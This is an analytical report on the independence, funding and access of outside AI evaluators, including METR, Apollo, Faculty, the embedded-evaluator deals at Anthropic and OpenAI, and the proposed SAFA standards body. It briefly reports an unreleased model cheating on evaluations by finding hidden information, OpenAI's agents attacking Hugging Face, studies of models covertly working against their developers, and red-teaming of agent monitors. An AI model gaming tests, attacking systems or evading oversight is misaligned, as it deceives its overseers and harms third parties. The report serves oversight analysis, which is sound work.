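Criticism of METR's ties reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators he wanted to bring inside AI companies. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to the Argentine news site El Destape. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

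Gyges draws partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to stay off that client's audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if it followed the accountants' rules.

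To address conflicts of interest, METR has a policy that commits it to reducing them where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Staff must write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself. Bak-Coleman argues that METR and similar organisations fail this test, because the public would not trust an evaluator of oil companies that had comparable ties to the oil industry.

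METR also appears willing to publish findings that embarrass developers. It reported that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated in difficult evaluations by finding hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It also helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and says it took no payment from OpenAI for that work.

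The criticism that METR lacks authority seems stronger than the criticism of its honesty. METR's ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that any of its findings are wrong. Another evaluator, with different donors and no shared office, could check those findings by repeating a sample of METR's measurements, as engineering colleges did with the auditors' readings in Gujarat. But even if METR is honest, it has no power to delay a release, just as INPO had no power to shut down Peach Bottom.

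### Evaluators that charge for their work

Many small evaluators can't raise $71 million from charities. Apollo Research, which also works with AI developers, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated", as they are in established industries. Epoch AI, a research institute that compares AI models and tracks their progress, says in *Support us* that it takes on paid projects for industry. The table compares METR with Apollo Research, Epoch AI and two commercial firms that CNBC described.

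| Organisation | Position on money | Remaining source of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free tokens | Donors and access to models |
| Apollo Research | Supports fair payment for evaluators and has a conflict of interest policy | Any developer that pays it |
| Epoch AI | Charges industry partners at least what consultants would and discloses the sponsorship | Repeat business; it also owns AI and semiconductor shares |
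| Vals AI | For-profit company that raised $40 million in August 2026 | Investors who expect it to grow |
| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Anthropic pays directly for its work inside the company | Anthropic's future contracts |

Fees have advantages. A developer that pays for an evaluation is less likely to waste the evaluator's time, and the evaluator can hire more people as demand grows. Vals AI went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Paid work can also make an organisation less reliant on donors. Epoch AI puts any profit from its industry work back into its mission, mainly to support research it publishes.

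But fees also bring back the client-pays problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" METR's advantage is smaller than it looks because, like a paid evaluator, it needs a developer's permission to test the developer's next model. An evaluator with many clients may even be freer to criticise one of them than a charity is to offend its largest donor.

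Epoch AI's shares create a milder conflict of interest. They are part of a diversified portfolio, so the institute gains little from flattering one company, but it benefits financially when the industry does well. That conflict is worth disclosing, but it hardly undermines the institute's comparison of two models.

### How long the money and the staff would last

METR doesn't publish how much each donor gives, so outsiders can't tell how badly it would suffer if one or two stopped giving. The effect would depend heavily on its costs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose METR employs 50 people and pays for everything from the $71 million. The costs per person below are invented and include computing, rent and other expenses.

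| Annual cost per person | Total annual cost | How long $71 million lasts | How long it lasts if donors withdraw a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $15 million | 4.7 years | 3.2 years |
| $600,000 | $30 million | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| $1 million | $50 million | 1.4 years | 11 months |

Higher salaries make it easier for METR to keep staff, but they also mean it needs new donors sooner. Savings and other income would make its money last longer, while hiring more people would use it up faster. If METR lost a third of the commitments, it could manage at the lowest cost, but at the highest it would have less than a year's money left.

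Several donors could also leave for the same reason, in which case having many of them would give little protection. A collapse in AI shares would shrink the fortunes of donors who invested in the industry, and a political campaign against effective altruism might make some foundations reluctant to give. METR's public funding from Britain and the European Union would help because it doesn't depend on share prices, though either could cut it to save money.

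METR now seems to have more trouble hiring researchers than raising money. Barnes once wrote that fundraising limited its recruitment, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". In 2026, after METR had raised far more, she told Business Insider that it was still struggling to hire enough researchers. METR isn't bound by the salary limits that apply to Britain's institute, but as a nonprofit it can't offer shares that might multiply in value.

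METR lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders. If they only assessed the four companies in its 2026 risk report, each company would get about six people. If two of those six left to work for a developer, METR's team for that company would shrink by a third, and new donations could not quickly replace what they knew about the company.

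## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has enough money to refuse developers' fees, but it still needs their permission to examine an unreleased model. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has largely kept that promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has offered narrower access to four.

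### Amodei's proposal and the bank examiners

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan to slow the pace at which AI models improve (Amodei, 2026). As a first step, he proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He was reacting partly to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. He also feared that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access that day.

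The evaluators would check that a developer follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its models and training methods are producing the behaviour it intends. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts". He also expected companies to agree on safety standards more easily if permanent evaluators could verify that everyone was keeping to them. A developer that slows down loses ground if its rivals only pretend to slow down, and evaluators working inside each company could detect that.

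Amodei cited banking as a precedent because regulators place supervisors inside some banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic later explained that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so examiners work on the premises to catch dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

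The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal power over the bank. The bank can't choose its examiner or send him away when he finds something awkward. Anthropic chose METR, and no general law requires it to let METR stay. In his essay, Amodei partly addresses this by asking governments to make the other frontier developers match Anthropic's commitment.

### The dispute over publication

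The companies had to settle who would control the findings before any evaluator could start work inside them. In October CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about leaks of trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. If a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, for example, an evaluator would want to tell the public, while the developer would want to keep the design from its competitors.

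Developers already had considerable control over what METR published. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) account of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A legal team may have a good reason to check a report for secrets, but it is harder to see why a communications team should have to approve an independent evaluation.

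The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because small evaluators are easier to attack than large technology companies. METR disclosed in August that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models, and had later probed its online systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An embedded team would hold far more valuable information.

### Anthropic's terms

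Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

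Evaluators still don't get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when they matter enough, after internal approval.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can only require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

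This lets METR object to a redaction but not restore the redacted passage to the report. Its objection could still embarrass Anthropic. If METR said that a redaction hid the main evidence for a serious risk, customers and politicians would want to know why, and Anthropic would find it hard to reassure them without publishing more.

The arrangement is the highest of three tiers. METR is the only evaluator in it.

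| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute publicly |
| Third, METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, having already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish when the review is finished. Some caution makes sense in this field because a detailed finding could help someone make a weapon. Redactions would deal with that danger without letting Anthropic block a whole report, as a right of approval does.

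METR's embedded staff also work separately from the rest of METR. Even colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the embedded staff can't consult most of the people best able to spot their mistakes. The separation may also leave them talking mainly to Anthropic's employees, which is a concern because METR's staff already have close friends at AI companies.

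### METR's money and Faculty's

Anthropic lists four requirements for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Independence means evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic and not rely on it financially or operationally. METR pays for its work with donations, although it accepts free use of the models.

Anthropic instead directly pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Faculty will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. Anthropic justified this by citing "the importance and urgency of this work", CNBC reported, and said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

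The fee may matter less than Anthropic's other business with Faculty's parent, Accenture. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and a harsh report from Faculty could put that business at risk. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, which gives Faculty some protection that a small paid evaluator lacks. But it's hard to see how Faculty meets Anthropic's requirement of financial independence for the work that Anthropic funds.

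Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. That averages at least $200 million a year each, but it covers AI safety broadly, including a developer's own research, and is not Faculty's fee or a fund for evaluators. Outside evaluation may get only a small part of it. Even a tenth of Anthropic's share, though, would be at least $20 million a year, more than METR received in contributions in 2024.

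### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI took longer to agree terms and was still negotiating when it fired the three employees it accused of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, named by CNBC as Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI rejected that explanation and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

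According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

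An outsider can't tell whose account of the dismissals is right. The three may have shared something that OpenAI had good reason to protect, even if they did so to help an evaluator. The effect on other employees is the same either way. Balesni says former colleagues worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to him or to third parties. An embedded evaluator relies on staff to point out what the documents leave out, and staff are less likely to do that if they are frightened.

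### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has its own task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
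| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) | Versions of the model saved during that run, with samples of its behaviour and monitoring records |
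| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved staff |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will spend four months checking four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims are useful to test because each could be false and OpenAI has an obvious interest in believing them all.

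Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo has less freedom to use what OpenAI employees tell it. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule is defensible because one employee's remark may be wrong or based on gossip, but the rule also gives OpenAI a say over some of the most revealing evidence.

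OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't raise a serious concern with them privately. Boeing's delegated staff, who dealt with their regulator through managers, had much the same problem.

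In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

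What METR can examine depends on the host company's terms. At Anthropic it can look into the company's risks, incidents and practices, but its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, within which it can set its own priorities. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but haven't settled what it will cover.

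Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment and can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results influence releases. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

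METR takes no payment for this work, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI pays the other three. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to criticise a client that might buy it.

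These projects are worthwhile, and no law forced OpenAI to start them, but they are much less than Altman promised. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators.

### Five minimum conditions

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out what embedding should involve. It was published on 18 September, two months before OpenAI announced its terms, and has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain from generous access and secure funding. The conditions are still a reasonable yardstick, since most of them would also protect the public.

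The letter's first condition is independence. A developer should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and deal openly with conflicts of interest. METR broadly meets this condition at Anthropic, although its staff's social ties remain a problem. Faculty's fee would be acceptable as long as it doesn't depend on the findings, but its parent company's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the rule against other significant business. SecureBio lacks editorial control because it needs permission to publish. At OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce also fall short because of limits on what they may publish, and Goodfire may be closer to a supplier than an independent evaluator.

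Next, developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to report disagreements with each other and with the company. Both companies have chosen more than one evaluator. Anthropic's evaluators cover a wider range of dangers because SecureBio works on biological weapons, whereas OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. But only METR has deep access at Anthropic, so no other evaluator there can fully check its conclusions. OpenAI's assessors have separate tasks, so they too will have few chances to disagree about the same evidence.

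The letter would let a developer redact information only temporarily, and only to protect things such as intellectual property, privacy or public safety. It would also let evaluators speak directly to the company's board. Anthropic's terms for METR come close, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have promised that redactions will expire or that METR can speak to the board. OpenAI has published many of its terms, and it is good that Apollo has the right to explain redactions. The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal models is harder to defend, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI.

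The letter also calls for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Donors fund METR's work at both companies, which protects its income but not its access. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work there, so Faculty's income has no such protection. OpenAI wouldn't need to retaliate against an assessor it disliked, because its first agreements are short and it could decline to make another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. A legal duty could make it harder for a developer to end the arrangement after a bad report, unless the developer could just replace the evaluator.

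The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This access includes private conversations with staff. Anthropic mostly meets the condition, but it also withholds model architecture and legally privileged material. OpenAI falls far short because it limits evaluators to selected models and a list of approved employees.

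Three of Transluce's leaders signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later their organisation accepted much weaker terms from OpenAI. They may have judged that a limited first assessment was the best way to get a better second one. But the decision also suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power when the only alternative is no access.

### What small teams can find

A shortage of time and staff could limit embedded evaluators even where access is good. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Evaluators with the same access as employees also have as much to read, and Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with it. INPO sends a team three or four times as large for a full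 review of one nuclear plant.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. Its three researchers had two days at OpenAI at first, then got six. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports the researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than people. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or left out important details. A team that stays for months should be able to check more of the evidence itself.

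But even one or two people can find serious problems if they know where to look. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and discovered several new weaknesses. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee also found new weaknesses in three weeks. These results are good evidence that outsiders notice things that developers miss. They can't show how many weaknesses remain, and the main argument for a larger team is that it could find more of them.

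METR has also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on the risks of automated AI research (5 November). It had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, before its staff worked inside the company. For its review of the February report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Employee-like access should let METR look for evidence that it wouldn't have known to request. The October review came out five days after Anthropic announced that access, so it is a poor test of how much embedding adds.

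Boise State Public Radio says that a recent outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models has already worried researchers and led some to call for regulation. OpenAI's assessors will need longer to produce anything comparable. Even if Apollo had started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until mid-March 2027.

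## Industry funds and the proposed standards body for frontier AI

When Anthropic agreed to pay Faculty directly, it said money for such work should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The leading developers already have a small pooled fund, but it pays for research, not for assessments of their models. In 2025 two researchers proposed a larger fund that would choose and pay the assessors. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body of their own, but they appear not to have launched it by early December.

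### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. In October 2023 it set up a fund of more than $10 million. METR alone received more than that in contributions in 2024. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the fund's contributors as the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, but not how much each gave.

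Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) explains that Meridian would administer the fund and draw on the member companies' technical expertise. The Frontier Model Forum described this administration as independent. The Forum took over the fund because Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, not because of a dispute over who should run it. The developers' own association now manages money meant for independent research on their products.

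The fund has made two rounds of grants. In December 2025 the Forum named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who had received over $5 million between them, or about $450,000 each on average. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes these projects:

- SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.
- Faculty is automating the search for biosecurity weaknesses in models.
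- Apollo Research is building monitors to catch scheming by agents without looking inside the model.
- Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

By late 2026 SecureBio and Faculty were evaluating Anthropic's work and Apollo was evaluating OpenAI's. A research grant from several donors makes an evaluator less dependent than a fee from the company it evaluates, but an evaluator that hopes for another grant still has a reason to stay on good terms with the Forum. Another grant may not come, because the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems and has not described a rule for refilling the fund.

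### A fund that would choose the assessors

Koivula and Tlaie want the Forum to provide the initial money for an AI Assessment Fund, perhaps by expanding the Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would then run the Assessment Fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They cite Meridian's role as a precedent, although Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published. Their design doesn't depend on Meridian, but it needs a plan for replacing an administrator that closes.

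The fund would set minimum standards for assessors, such as a record of finding weaknesses in models and good security of their own. It would also move assessors to a different company after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and punish companies that retaliate. The Gujarat experiment supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company, though it can't show how much a pool achieves by itself.

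Each company's contribution would follow a simple formula:

0.05% × capital spending on general-purpose AI = annual contribution

| Capital spending | Contribution |
|---|---|
| $19 billion, the bottom of Koivula and Tlaie's range | $9.5 million |
| $100 billion, the top of their range | $50 million |
| $176 billion | $88 million, about the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute |

Koivula and Tlaie point out that $10 million to $50 million is close to what large American companies pay to have their accounts audited. The contribution would grow with a company's spending, so the fund wouldn't have to renegotiate it every year. But it would also shrink if companies built fewer data centres, even though their existing models would be no safer. The FDA avoids this problem by working out how much it needs and dividing the bill among drug companies.

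The formula also depends heavily on what counts as capital spending. The term normally covers things a company buys and keeps for years, such as buildings and chips, but not salaries. Koivula and Tlaie would count only capital spending related to developing general-purpose AI, but their range of $19 billion to $100 billion for leading companies doesn't separate out that part. A data centre may train a frontier model one month and run other companies' software the next, so somebody would have to decide how much of its cost to include.

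A developer that rents its computing could have huge AI costs but little capital spending, so it might pay far less than a rival that trained a similar model on its own chips. Charging developers for all the computing they use, owned or rented, would be fairer.

### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would go beyond handing out money by writing tests for the most capable models and helping to carry them out. The proposal copied financial self-regulation, an idea that Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) had already suggested, but Hassabis could bring in one of the largest developers.

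In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that industry provide most of the standards body's funding, because the body would have to attract excellent staff and pay for computing. The federal government would oversee it. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he doesn't say who would appoint them or how many seats the companies would have.

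The body would decide which models count as frontier models by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or evade their safeguards. Government agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass testing before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

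"Up to 30 days" is a weak promise, because a developer that handed over its model two days before release would meet it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a better rule. Even a month is short compared with the 8 to 12 months a typical drug approval takes, so the delay seems a modest burden for a developer.

Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also wants it to update the tests about every three months at first, which would require a permanent technical staff.

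Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory, as well as independent audits of whether companies met the standards. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power from the start to block a release.

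### How brokers fund their own supervisor

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join and pay fees, which depend partly on their revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

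Critics think these safeguards haven't made FINRA strict enough. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records of complaints and past violations and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises on securities litigation, so it has an interest in the result. FINRA's rule also gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by reducing its staff, and some firms may have got rid of risky brokers in time. But if all 13 had done that, SLCG would probably have had more trouble finding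 them.

FINRA still has advantages over an auditor that a brokerage hires for itself. A firm that dislikes its findings can't switch to a more lenient supervisor or stop paying without giving up most of its business. Industry fees also mean that FINRA doesn't rely on Congress for its budget. These advantages depend on compulsory membership. Outsiders can also complain to the SEC when FINRA is too lenient.

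### From an executive order to SAFA

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was considering an AI body modeled on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the SEC would have overseen the body. David Sacks, who has generally opposed technology regulation, thought Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

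*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration. The most detailed account, the Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li, 李), summarises reporting by The Information and says that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

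On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight. The companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

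Much of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from people who spoke to The Information without giving their names.

| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working together on a standards body | OpenAI, on the record |
| They had discussed one before Amodei's essay of 12 September | Unnamed sources |
| SAFA would start in late 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
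| It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors | Unnamed sources |
| It would spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary safety commitments | Unnamed sources |
| The working group has discussed particular people for the top posts | Unnamed sources, who said that some had not been approached |

The possible chief executives and chairs reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was a possible scientific adviser, as was Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. If Barnes accepted while still running METR, she would be advising a body that certified METR and its competitors, and would at least have to stay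 out of those decisions.

There was little public sign of SAFA over the next two months. On 29 September the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. According to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who holds that post, asked developers in November to agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI's founders again called for shared rules, and Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

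### What SAFA would leave out

SAFA would copy FINRA's funding without the compulsory membership and government supervisor that make it work. A developer could leave when it disliked a finding, or never join. INPO also began as a voluntary body, but a regulator could close its members' reactors, and the members' insurer read INPO's reports. SAFA would have no such regulator or insurer, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined.

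The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a better model for part of the proposed body's work. Congress created this non-profit after the Enron scandal to oversee auditors, and it inspects audit firms and can punish them. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, and larger companies pay more. The SEC approves the budget and appoints the board.

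The firms that the PCAOB inspects provide little of its income, and the companies that provide most of it can't refuse to pay. SAFA would also certify auditors, but its funding would come voluntarily from the developers those auditors examine. A compulsory levy on developers would give such a body a steadier income, and a board appointed from outside would make it harder for developers to reward lenient auditors.

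But Congress can repeal even a levy set in law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, moved its work to the SEC and ended the levy. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in that kind of bill, which needs only a simple majority. The PCAOB's opponents could try again with an ordinary bill, but they would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, whereas a company could leave SAFA by sending a letter.

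### Control by the largest members

Nguyen and colleagues compare a body funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. A pool weakens the financial tie between developer and assessor because no single developer pays for its own assessment, but the tie would still be strong in a pool with only three members. If they paid equal shares, SAFA would lose a third of its income if one left. INPO spreads its dues over 22 companies, so few of them could do as much damage by leaving.

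Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the usual remedy, putting independent people on the board, is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest and lose sight of the public's priorities. They would instead use money from outside the industry to fund the standards that define a safe model, have companies pay for shared testing equipment, and have organisations with a record of serving the public carry out the evaluations.

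This division puts company money where it can do the least harm. A developer could gain a lot by influencing the pass mark, but gains little by paying for the computers on which somebody else runs a test. Outside money for writing the standards is hard to find, but that work should cost much less than running large tests, so a modest public grant might cover it.

Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit funding and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either one. That would help evaluators such as METR, whose access still depends on developers' permission. SAFA's founders could agree to such terms without waiting for Congress.

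### Smaller and open-model developers

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Cohere competes with SAFA's founders, and both he and they have an interest in the outcome.

Hassabis proposes exempting any model below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities. A levy based on spending would also be light for a small firm. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate, a developer with $100 million of eligible spending would pay $50,000. Other costs don't shrink in the same way, because a company of any size needs lawyers, security staff and engineers to get through a review. In November, Sacks called Amodei's plan for compulsory audits and embedded evaluators "regulatory capture" and said that large developers could absorb such fixed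 costs but makers of small custom models could not.

The exemption doesn't help a small company that builds a frontier model. Li reports that SAFA would probably leave Meta and many open-model developers out of its first assessments, but could include them later if their models became capable enough. By then the founders would have set the thresholds and tests. Giving open-model developers seats from the start, as Hassabis suggests, would address much of the complaint.

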